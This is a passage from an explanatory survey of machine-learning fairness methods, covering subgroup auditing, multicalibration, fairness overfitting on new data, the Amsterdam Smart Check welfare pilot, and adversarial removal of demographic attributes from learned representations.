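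Because each group's disparity is multiplied by its size, a lender can treat a small group severely and still meet the limit. A group with 1% of the population and a 50-point disparity has a weighted disparity of 0.005, the same as a group with 10% of the population and a 5-point disparity. With γ at 0.005, a group smaller than 0.5% meets the limit however the lender treats it. An average over many games can similarly hide a few in which an agent behaves terribly.

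Disparities are weighted by group size because estimates for small groups are noisy. In a sample of 1,000 people, a group of 1% has ten members, and chance alone typically moves its approval rate by about 16 points. But the weighting still discounts the group when there is enough data to measure it well. In a sample of a million, the same group has 10,000 members, and the lender can measure its approval rate to within about a point, yet a 50-point disparity still counts as 0.005. The single number γ sets both how small a group the lender may ignore and how large a gap it may leave, although sampling noise justifies only the first.

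### Why checking every subgroup is hard

No imperfect model can be fair to every possible subgroup, because one subgroup consists of exactly the people the model gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by simple rules on protected attributes, such as "black women over 60". If the rules are simple enough, one large sample gives accurate estimates of unfairness for every group at once.

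Finding the worst group is harder. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, a rule can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it, which makes 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, which is computationally hard in the worst case, so an auditor can't count on a shortcut.

In that problem, a learner has a family of rules and a set of labeled examples. If some rule in the family predicts the labels clearly better than a coin flip, the learner must find one that does at least somewhat better than a coin flip. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to be perfect.

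To turn auditing into this problem, treat the lender's decisions as the labels and try to predict them from protected attributes alone. Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants, and one group has a share s of the applicants and an approval rate that is d below 50%. Guess "refused" for everyone in the group and "approved" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

0.5 + 2 × s × d

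In the first example, guessing "refused" for black women and "approved" for everyone else is correct for 300 of the 400 applicants. That is 75%, which matches 0.5 + 2 × 0.125. The worst-treated group is therefore the one whose membership best predicts the decisions, so an auditor can find unfairness by finding good predictors.

Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard in the worst case even for simple families of rules. Under standard assumptions about computation, then, no fast method can audit every possible dataset. But common methods such as logistic regression often find good predictors in practice, and on data where they do, they can also be used for auditing. An audit requires only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the true outcomes.

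### The learner and the auditor

The Lagrangian method keeps a separate penalty weight for each constraint, which is impractical with millions of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues instead set up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. Each round of the version they tested has two steps:

1. The learner trains a model to minimize prediction error plus the penalties on all the groups that the auditor has named so far.
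2. The auditor examines the average behavior of all the models so far and looks for the group with the greatest unfairness. If that exceeds γ, it names the group, which adds to the group's penalty.

A group's penalty weight depends on how often the auditor names it. In the experiments the maximum weight was 10, so a group named in a fifth of the rounds would have a weight of 2. The final product picks one of all the models at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

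If both players always found their best move, the game would settle at the lowest error that the limits allow. A solution always exists, because a model that gives everyone the same answer is fair to every subgroup. In practice, both players approximated their best moves with linear regression. The theorem also allows unfairness to exceed γ by about 1 divided by the maximum weight. With a maximum weight of 10, that is 0.1, several times the unfairness of the unconstrained model in the main experiment. The evidence for the method at these settings therefore comes from the experiments.

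### What subgroup fairness cost

The main experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. Kearns and colleagues chose 18 protected attributes, most of them about race, such as the racial makeup of the population and the police force, and the average income of each racial group. Each subgroup was a set of communities defined by whether a weighted sum of the 18 attributes passed a cutoff.

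The resulting models ranged from one with an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with an error of about 21% and no unfairness that the auditor could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would have an error of 30%, so even the fairest model was more accurate than that.

A follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), examined how much error rises as subgroup unfairness falls. On the same crime data, unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 as the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group containing a tenth of the communities, that is like cutting a 26-point disparity to less than 5 points. Removing the small remainder raised the error further, by about another five points. On records of 396 students, by contrast, the method eliminated all the unfairness it could detect while raising the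 error by two points.

The follow-up also tested whether gerrymandering happens without being designed. The researchers trained models to equalize false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then ran the subgroup auditor on them. In three of the four datasets, all but the one of law students, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained in the game. Still, on every dataset except the student records, reducing unfairness on single attributes also reduced it for subgroups, though by less than the game did.

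All these results were measured on the training data, so they don't show how the models would treat new cases. They also depend on the auditor, which can miss the worst group and make a model look fairer than it is. To check for such misses, Kearns and colleagues reran the crime experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured about 400 subgroups directly. At first, 61% of them had an unfairness above 0.02, but after about 1,300 rounds none was above 0.0028.

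During training, the bias reversed several times. The first model wrongly predicted high crime more often in mostly white communities. By round 7 it did so more often in mostly black ones, and by round 13 it had switched back. These swings resemble those of the penalty weight in the Lagrangian method. They shrank over time, but on census data the game still had not settled after 180,000 rounds. The direct check is good evidence that the auditor worked correctly when there were two attributes, but nobody could run that check with 18 attributes.

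### Chest X-rays and faces

In 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues reported a related problem in deep networks, where making a network fairer on one attribute made it less fair on another. They trained a network to detect five conditions on chest X-rays, with a penalty on the difference in average loss between men and women. The table shows the network's AUC on test images for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs.

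| Condition | Penalty | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | No | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.088 |
| Consolidation | Yes | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.016 |
| Pleural effusion | No | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.030 |
| Pleural effusion | Yes | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.059 |

For consolidation, the AUC gap between men and women nearly closed, mostly through leveling down, as the AUC fell by 0.061 for men and rose by 0.011 for women. For pleural effusion, the same penalty nearly doubled the gap. Averaged over the five conditions, the gap narrowed from 0.047 to 0.028, and the AUC rose for both sexes.

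When Cherepanova and colleagues divided the consolidation results by age, they found larger differences between age groups with the penalty than without it, even though the penalty looks like a modest success on the figures above. The penalty contained no term for age, so nothing in training discouraged larger age differences. The test set had only 234 images, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

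A face recognition network showed a similar pattern. The researchers made the network separate women's faces more widely during training instead of adding a penalty. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3% of the images the network began to get wrong after the change, but in only 3.8% of those it began to get right. On a second set of faces, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian people, whom the original network recognized least well, and by 2.6 points for Indian people.

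Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that this unfairness arises because a network gives similar internal features to images that look alike. Images of people of similar age or skin tone therefore tend to be close together, and shifting the boundary between two answers to close one gap can change the answers for many of these people at once.

The side effects were sometimes beneficial. Randomly swapping some of the men's identity labels in the training data also narrowed the sex gap, and it raised accuracy for Asian people by 1.5 points, more than for any other group.

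### Penalties on combinations of attributes

More recent penalties include combinations of attributes from the start. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) penalize the distance covariance between a model's predictions and all the protected attributes taken together. Distance covariance measures whether pairs of people who differ more in their attributes also tend to get more different predictions. It is zero only when predictions are independent of the attributes and of every combination of them. It also works for age in years, without dividing it into bands.

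On the COMPAS data, they first penalized only the difference between white and nonwhite defendants. This brought the two groups' average predictions closer but left gaps between men and women and among the nonwhite groups. They then penalized differences across sex, ethnicity and age together, using two versions of their measure. Accuracy on test data fell from 66.3% to 64.6% with one version and 63.2% with the other. Their measure of differences between the subgroups' average predictions fell from 0.25 to 0.10 and 0.09, respectively.

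The version that kept more accuracy also penalizes dependence among the protected attributes themselves, such as the association between age and ethnicity in the COMPAS data. No change to the model can remove that dependence. This version also became unstable at high penalty weights.

Some disparities remained among the youngest and oldest defendants, probably because the training data had too few of them, including only 71 people over 65. On 100,000 car insurance policies, where the subgroups were larger, the second version cut the same measure of unfairness from 0.081 to 0.006, while prediction error rose by less than 1%.

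### Groups too small to measure

With enough attributes, almost every subgroup is tiny. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the subgroups in the Communities and Crime data, treating each of 18 attributes as a yes or no. This gives 262,144 combinations, but only 1,180 contain any communities, and 1,175 of those contain 19 or fewer.

Kim and colleagues respond by setting a minimum size for full combinations of attributes. Their penalty covers each single attribute, each pair, and every full combination that contains more than a set share of the data. On the crime data the share was 1%, which leaves just five full combinations. The error in measuring unfairness grows only slowly with the number of groups but depends heavily on the size of the smallest one. A single adversary, a second model that looks for differences between the groups'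 predictions, covers all the groups.

They include single attributes because limits on subgroups don't necessarily protect larger groups. Suppose the women in a population form 50 separate subgroups, each with 1% of the population and an approval rate 5 points below the overall rate. Each subgroup has an unfairness of only 0.0005, but women as a whole have an unfairness of 0.025. On the crime data, the method of Kim and colleagues did better on single attributes than the game between learner and auditor. It did not guarantee fairness for small subgroups, even with a low minimum size.

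A penalty that includes very small groups can do harm, because it pushes the model to correct gaps that are due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a penalty called SAFER that gives little weight to a gap unless it is too large for chance to explain at 95% confidence. In one version of census income data, the average subgroup had about five high earners in the training set. With so few, the gap in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies would have to be about 44 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

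The benefit is clearest on a small German credit dataset, where almost no gap could be distinguished from chance. With SAFER, the loss stayed at about 0.53 up to a penalty weight of 20. Without the threshold, the loss rose to about 0.69, the same as for a model that predicts a 50% chance for everyone. The penalty had left the model unable to predict, while removing gaps that may not have existed.

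On five datasets, SAFER also had a lower loss than an ordinary squared-gap penalty when both methods had at least halved the measured unfairness. The difference was 0.028 on the census data and under 0.01 on the other four datasets. The comparison favors SAFER because it counted only statistically supported gaps as unfairness. Part of SAFER's advantage came from a better surrogate for yes-or-no decisions, and removing the statistical threshold made no difference on COMPAS.

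SAFER has the opposite weakness to a penalty that responds to noise. It does almost nothing about a real 20-point gap in a small group if the data cannot confirm it. More data on the group would help. If the group's rate is near 50%, it needs about 96 members for a 10-point gap to reach the threshold. A random sample would need about 19,000 records to include that many members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, so it may be cheaper to seek them out. With 96 members, SAFER would begin to correct a 10-point gap, while the size-times-disparity rule would still count it as just 0.0005.

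### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently developed another approach, multicalibration, which requires accurate scores in every subgroup instead of equal rates. Suppose 100 applicants score 0.8 and 80 of them repay, so the score looks well calibrated. If 45 of the 50 older applicants repay but only 35 of the 50 younger ones do, multicalibration would require scores of about 0.9 for the older applicants and 0.7 for the younger ones.

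*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines multicalibration as approximate calibration in every group in a chosen collection. Multi-accuracy is weaker and requires only that each group's average score match its average outcome.

This avoids one of the main difficulties with equal rates. Each group's scores have to match that group's outcomes, so correcting one group does not require making another worse off. A model that scored everyone by their true chance of repaying would be calibrated in every group large enough to measure, whatever their base rates. Its error rates could still differ between groups, as Hedden's coin example showed.

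Multicalibration is also a weaker requirement. Suppose every black woman who applies has a 40% chance of repaying and everybody else has a 60% chance. A lender with perfectly accurate scores and a cutoff of 0.5 would refuse every black woman and approve everyone else. Its scores would be multicalibrated, but its decisions would show the pattern that a subgroup penalty is meant to prevent. If the 40% figure reflects biased records, multicalibration reproduces the bias. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) distinguishes measures based on calibration, which assess a model while taking the data as given, from measures based on rates, which can also reveal bias in the data.

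Both approaches face the problem of searching for groups. The multicalibration algorithm also relies on agnostic learning and protects only a chosen collection of groups. Dwork and colleagues make this limit precise by showing that multicalibration is roughly equivalent to passing a test in which an auditor sees people, their scores and their outcomes, and must tell whether the outcomes are real or drawn at random according to the scores. A multicalibrated model passes this test with every auditor in a specified class. An auditor outside that class who can recognize a more complicated group might still find that group's scores badly wrong.

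### Who writes the list

Someone has to choose which attributes to protect before any of these methods can be used. Kearns and colleagues describe a 2017 Facebook policy that protected a group against hate speech only if every attribute defining it was on a list. The list included race, sex, religion and several others, but not age. ProPublica reported that the rules protected white men but not black children. The policy covered every combination of the listed attributes, as subgroup fairness would, but still left out a group that most people would have wanted to protect.

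Fairness researchers also choose which groups to measure. In the COMPAS data, Lee and colleagues merged Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" because they made up less than 1% of the sample. The average for the merged category could then hide a large gap for either group. Kearns and colleagues list 18 protected features in the crime data, but note that the list leaves out others that arguably deserve protection, including some about sex. A developer may also have no record of an attribute, in which case neither a penalty nor an auditor can use it.

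A fairness penalty can miss kinds of unfairness it doesn't measure, just as it can miss subgroups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. A model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and gives more credit for income to the other. A penalty on approval rates would not detect this difference, which could affect what each applicant needs to do to qualify next time.

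An ethics penalty therefore protects the groups its designers listed. Other groups may also benefit, as subgroups did in most of the datasets where Kearns and colleagues equalized rates by single attribute, or they may end up worse off, as some age groups apparently did in the X-ray study. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't push training toward either. Searching over combinations of the listed attributes covers many more groups, since 18 attributes define about 387 million, but it misses any group that only an unlisted attribute would identify.

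## Whether fairness achieved in training holds on new data

A penalty can also fail to protect the groups it does measure. Training narrows the gap between groups on past cases, but a lender wants it to stay narrow for future applicants. Suppose a lender trains four models with a penalty on the difference in average scores between men and women, and all four reduce that difference to zero on the training data.

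| Model | Approval gap among training applicants | Among other applicants from the same year | Among applicants two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| L | 1 point | 14 points | 14 points |
| M | 1 point | 2 points | 12 points |
| N | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points |

The penalty is zero for every model, so it gives the lender no reason to prefer N. Model K is a surrogate failure, in which the average scores match but the approval rates don't. Model L has overfitted to the penalty, closing the gap only for the people in its training data. Model M treats men and women alike in the population its data came from, but the gap reopens when the population changes.

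The remedies differ too. K needs a surrogate that follows decisions more closely, and L needs more data or a smaller network. M needs data from the later population, which did not exist when the lender trained M.

### When the surrogate falls and the gap does not

To find a surrogate failure, a developer has to measure the real gap on the same data that the penalty acts on. One experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues allows this measurement. They set aside a fifth of their 223,413 chest X-rays as validation images and applied the fairness penalty to those instead of the training images. They measured fairness as the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over five conditions.

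On the validation images, the difference in AUC was 0.007 without a penalty. It was 0.010 with a penalty on the difference in average loss, 0.009 with one for equalized odds and 0.008 with one for demographic parity. These increases are tiny, and the gap was small to begin with. But overfitting would have made the gap smaller on the images that the penalty acted on, so it can't explain the increases. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that the penalties were "bad proxies" for the difference in AUC.

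A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks people within that group. Raising every man's raw score by the same amount changes the men's average loss but not their ranking, so their AUC stays the same. A network can therefore equalize the losses without equalizing the AUCs. The equalized odds penalty also divided the number of wrong predictions in each group by the total number of people in the group, not by the number to whom the error rate applies. If a condition is more common in men than in women, this penalty can be zero even when the false positive rates differ.

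### How a large network can satisfy a penalty by memorizing

A network with enough parameters can learn the right answer for every person in its training data. Suppose the lender's network gives a score of 0.99 to every past applicant who repaid and 0.01 to every one who defaulted. The loss is then about 0.01 for each person, so men and women have the same average loss, and both groups have error rates of zero. A penalty on the gap in losses or errors is therefore zero and has nothing to correct. Among new applicants, the same network might be wrong about 10% of men and 25% of women, but the penalty doesn't include those mistakes because it is computed only on the training data.

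Demographic parity is different because even perfect predictions violate it when base rates differ between groups, so the penalty stays above zero. But the network can close the gap by changing its predictions for particular people it has memorized, which may not change its predictions for anyone else.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) used photographs of celebrities to test how a network's size affects MinDiff, a penalty on differences between groups' score distributions. In one network too small to fit the training data, the penalty cut the gap in false negative rates on test images from 48% to 37%. In networks large enough to fit the data, it had a negligible effect and sometimes slightly increased both the gap and the error. One of the smaller networks had the lowest test error within a fairness limit, so a developer who uses this penalty has to consider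 fairness when choosing the network's size.

A network can also overfit to a penalty when few people in the data have group labels. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained models with MinDiff on census income data, using all the records for the prediction loss but only 0.1% of them, a few dozen people, for the penalty. The gap in false positive rates between groups soon vanished among those few dozen people but kept growing on test data. When group labels were plentiful, the gap was small on both training and test data. Developers often have few group labels because many organizations don't record race or aren't allowed to use it.

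### X-rays and faces in 2021

Cherepanova and colleagues warned early about this problem in deep networks. The table shows the average AUC gap between men and women in their X-ray experiments, with each penalty applied to the training images.

| Penalty | Training images | Validation images (about 44,700) | Test images (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
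| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Without a penalty, the training gap was already only 0.002, so there was almost nothing to reduce. On the test images, the equalized odds penalty nearly doubled the gap, from 0.047 to 0.087. Applying the penalties to the validation images instead did not help, and the test gaps ranged from 0.054 to 0.091.

The test set is too small to support the claim that these penalties cause harm. If 15 of 117 women have a condition and the true AUC is 0.8, chance alone typically moves the measured AUC by about 0.07, and it moves the gap between two such groups even more. Averaging over five conditions removes only some of this noise. On the validation set, which is almost 200 times as large, the gap was 0.007 both with and without the equalized odds penalty, so the safer conclusion is that the penalty had no effect.

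The evidence from face recognition is stronger. The method that separated women's faces more widely during training, rather than penalizing a gap, cut the accuracy gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, it raised the gap from 4.2 points to 8.1. Accuracy fell by 5 points for women and by about 1 point for men.

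The network's internal features help explain this, because they show that it became better at grouping photographs of the women in its training data but not photographs of new women. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, or vector, and vectors for the same person should point in similar directions. For women in the training data, the average angle between a photograph's vector and the mean vector for that woman fell from 35.6 to 27.5 degrees. For new women, it rose from 48.3 to 50.0 degrees.

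Whether the smaller gap is useful depends on whom the system has to recognize. An office door system that recognizes only employees whose photographs were in the training data might keep the 1.4-point gap, but a system that has to recognize strangers would have the 8.1-point gap. Test data therefore have to differ from the training data in the same way as the cases the system will handle.

Cherepanova and colleagues also trained face recognition networks with a true penalty on the difference in average loss between men and women. The penalty narrowed the gap in training but greatly reduced training accuracy, and it left the gap on other images roughly unchanged. They considered whether this was a surrogate failure. During training, the network identifies each person through a final layer, but in use it discards that layer and compares features directly, so the fairness might have existed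 only in the discarded layer. When they put the layer back and measured accuracy on the validation images again, the gap was no smaller, so they attributed the result to overfitting.

### How far the training gap understates the real one

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overfitting directly in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They define the fairness generalization error as

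average of (gap in the population − gap in the training data)

where the average covers many random draws of the training data. On the COMPAS records, with sex as the protected attribute, they found a noticeable error for plain training and for all three penalties they tried, especially when data were scarce. Some penalties reduced the error slightly, while others increased it, in certain cases to twice that of plain training.

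A penalty can double this error and still shrink the gap that people experience. Suppose plain training leaves a gap of 12 points on the training data and 13 in the population, an error of 1 point. If a penalty reduces the gaps to 1 and 3 points, the error doubles to 2 points, but the population gap falls by 10. The developer would still be wrong to report a gap of 1 point instead of 3.

Part of the error comes from chance. Laakom and colleagues define the population gap as the average gap in fresh samples. Small samples, like small batches, show a gap even when the model is fair. A penalty can remove a chance gap from the training data, but it can't prevent chance gaps in new samples.

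They also proved an upper limit on the error for demographic parity. In its simplest form, for n training examples with n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups, it is

√(n/2 × dependence) × [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)]

The dependence is the mutual information between the trained model and the people in its training data, so a model that memorizes individuals has a higher limit. The bracket depends on how the data divide between the groups. For 1,000 people, it is about 0.004 if they are split evenly and about 0.011 if they are split 900 to 100, which makes the limit on the error 2.7 times as high. If the dependence stays the same, a lender with nine men for every woman in its data needs about 7,700 people to get the same limit as a lender with 1,000 people split evenly. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the smallest of the four groups defined by attribute and outcome, such as women who defaulted.

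Because of this result, Laakom and colleagues tried splitting every training batch equally between the two groups. The table shows the demographic parity gap on COMPAS test data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Penalty | 250 examples, ordinary batches | 250, balanced | 2,500 examples, ordinary batches | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
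| Statistical dependence | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing narrowed the gap in every case. With 2,500 examples, it cut the gap about tenfold for two of the penalties but by only 7% for the prejudice remover. More data did not help the prejudice remover either, which suggests that overfitting is not the main cause of its remaining gap.

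The theorem does not fully explain the improvement, because balanced batches repeat people from the smaller group without adding new ones, so n₀ and n₁ stay the same. Balancing may work mostly because a batch with only a few women gives a very noisy estimate of the gap. A tiny gap is worth having only if the model still predicts well.

### Training on a guarantee

Laakom and colleagues calculate their limits after training, and each point in their experiments took 1,050 runs. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, instead make the limit part of the objective. Their training minimizes

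(1 − λ) × upper limit on the error + λ × upper limit on the gap

Both limits hold for the whole population with a probability the developer chooses, such as 95%. To limit the gap, the method calculates a range for each group's true approval rate and assumes the worst combination. Suppose the lender approves 40% of men and 38% of women in the training data, and the true rates could be from 35% to 45% for men and from 30% to 46% for women. The training gap is 2 points, but the limit is 15, the difference between 45% and 30%. A model trained to minimize this limit is less likely to close the gap by fitting individuals closely, because closer fitting widens the ranges.

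The width of each range depends on the size of the group and on how far training has moved from a prior, a weighting of possible models that the developer fixes before looking at the data. The theory originally covered classifiers that pick a model at random for each decision. Bastian and colleagues show that such a classifier can seem fair even when the models it picks from are not. Suppose one model approves all men and no women, and another approves all women and no men. Picking between them with equal probability gives both groups an approval rate of 50%, so the gap is zero, although each model discriminates completely. Bastian and colleagues therefore extended the guarantee to a single fixed model.

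In tests on data about income, reoffending, credit and medical spending, the guaranteed limits were mostly close to the measured gaps. The exception was the fixed model on the medical data, the dataset with the most features. All the models were weighted votes among simple rules that each compare one feature with a cutoff. The results cover two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and they do not show that the method would give useful limits for a deep network.

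The guarantee also requires every training example to be an independent draw from the population on which the model will be used. A lender that trains on last year's applicants gets no guarantee about next year's if the applicant population changes.

### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

A welfare project in Amsterdam shows how hard it can be to keep a correction working in practice. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrong flag harms the applicant. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model and reported the story with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

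Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, none of which was sex, nationality or age. The city defined the model as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. By this measure, the first model failed a test on applications from 2021 and 2022. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

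The city reweighted the training data instead of adding a penalty. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from others. It did the reverse for applications that did not merit investigation. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, although Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had widened.

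In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June through August, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a consulting contract.

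The training data differed greatly from the applications in the pilot. More than half of the past investigations had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports considers this a likely reason for the excess flags, which a higher cutoff could have fixed. It found no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

A change like this can reopen a gap even if the model's error rates stay the same. The share of a group that a model wrongly flags is

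false positive rate × share of the group whose applications are sound

In the figures for the first model, about 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch ones were sound. A corrected model that wrongly flagged 16% of each group would therefore have a false positive rate of about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 30% for Dutch ones. At those rates, if 90% of applications in both groups were sound in a new population, it would wrongly flag 36% of non-Dutch applicants and 27% of Dutch ones. This would hurt non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot hurt Dutch ones, so the change in base rates cannot be the whole explanation.

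Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean a gap of 4.4 percentage points, about twice what chance alone typically produces. The labels may also have contributed, because the city admitted that deciding what merits investigation was partly subjective. The pilot is good evidence that the correction did not last, but weaker evidence of the cause.

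When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening every application. The city's analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so ending the pilot did not remove the bias from the city's decisions.

### From new people to new requirements

Amsterdam's model met one requirement on one set of applications and then failed it on another. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework, Aligned-PAC learning, that treats such a failure as a problem of generalizing across requirements. Ordinary learning theory deals with a single loss on a single population and gives the number of examples a model needs to do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC learning deals with a large family of requirements, called proxies, each with its own loss, population and limit. The aim is for a model trained on some proxies to meet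 the others too.

One requirement might be that a model wrongly flags at most 15% of women with sound applications, and another might set the same limit for recent migrants. A limit on the gap between two groups does not fit the framework directly, because each requirement has to be an average over one population. As with the constraints described earlier, beating one limit does not make up for missing another.

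Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average violation over the whole family of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. They also describe how to check a finished model. Suppose a developer wants to show that the model violates at most 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1, where losses range from 0 to 1. The developer draws 120 new requirements at random, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 120. A model that doesn't meet the standard has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

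Estimating the size of the misalignment gap takes far more new requirements than the pass-or-fail test. To get within 0.05 of it with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 14,000. They also prove that, in the worst case, halving the permitted error makes any method need about four times as many. The pass-or-fail test needs only twice as many when the developer halves the permitted share of missed requirements. Neither result depends on how large the model is or how it was trained, so both apply even to a network that has memorized its training data.

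The test covers only the family of requirements the developer wrote. If every requirement in Amsterdam had used applications from 2021 and 2022, Smart Check could have passed them all and still failed in 2023. Adding near-copies of the same requirement would not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose new requirements, but note that it might share the model's blind spots.

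They also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the model is failing, much as the Lagrangian method raises λ. This training method is guaranteed to meet all the training requirements if some model can meet them all with room to spare and each round of training finds a good enough model. The first condition can fail for fairness, since some sets of fairness criteria cannot all be met when base rates differ between groups.

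Except in simple cases, researchers do not yet know how many requirements a model must train on before it does well on new ones. If a developer chooses among a million fixed models and can measure each one's losses exactly, about 3,500 requirements are enough to estimate every model's failure rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. A neural network can take so many forms that limits of this kind are usually too loose to be useful. A developer can test whether a network's fairness extends to new requirements, but cannot yet work out in advance how much training that would take.

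## Whether the penalty changes the model's internal representations

Two networks can satisfy the same fairness penalty in different ways. One never infers an applicant's sex, while the other infers it and then cancels its effect on the score, much as the small model in Kamishima and colleagues' simulation canceled the group difference.

To tell the two apart, a developer has to look at the network's representation of each applicant, the list of numbers that its inner layers compute and pass to the final layer. These numbers may contain information about sex, and the network's decisions may or may not depend on that information.

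### Training against an adversary

The main tool for removing an attribute from a representation is adversarial training. It divides the lender's network into an encoder, which turns an application into a representation, and a classifier, which turns the representation into a score. A second network, the adversary, tries to read the applicant's sex from the representation. Each round has two steps:

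1. The adversary adjusts its parameters to guess sex more accurately.
2. The encoder and classifier adjust theirs to lower the total below.

total = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts sex poorly. If the representation ends up with no information about sex, every classifier built on it must approve men and women at the same rate, including classifiers trained later. A penalty on outputs can't guarantee this. But the adversary's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a different network might still predict sex from the representation.

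Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained an encoder to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's representations. Each group made up half of the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and training brought the adversary's accuracy down to about that level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations.

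| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it did better than guessing every time. For gender and age, adversarial training removed only about a fifth of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

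Even with an attacker accuracy of 56%, a lender whose decisions followed the attacker's guesses would have a 12-point gap in approval rates. It might, for instance, approve 56% of one group and 44% of the other.

Attackers also recovered the attributes from the tweets on which the adversary had trained, so overfitting does not explain the result. Elazar and Goldberg traced part of the leak to rare words typical of one group, which probably appeared too few times for training to change how the encoder represented them. Another likely reason is that the adversary trained against an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker trained on a fixed one.

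Training against five adversaries at once helped only a little, lowering the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn its main task at all. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should never trust the adversary's own score and should check the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. On new tweets, their attacker's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%.

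### Word vectors that kept their clusters

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in the word embeddings that Bolukbasi's team had tried to debias. The team identified a gender direction, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and removed each neutral word's component along it, which eliminated the bias as measured along that direction.

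Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the original embeddings and used an algorithm, given no gender labels, to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also tested embeddings trained with an extra loss term that gathered gender information into a single number, which users could then drop. Clusters of those embeddings matched 85.6% of the time. A classifier trained on 1,000 gender-associated words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

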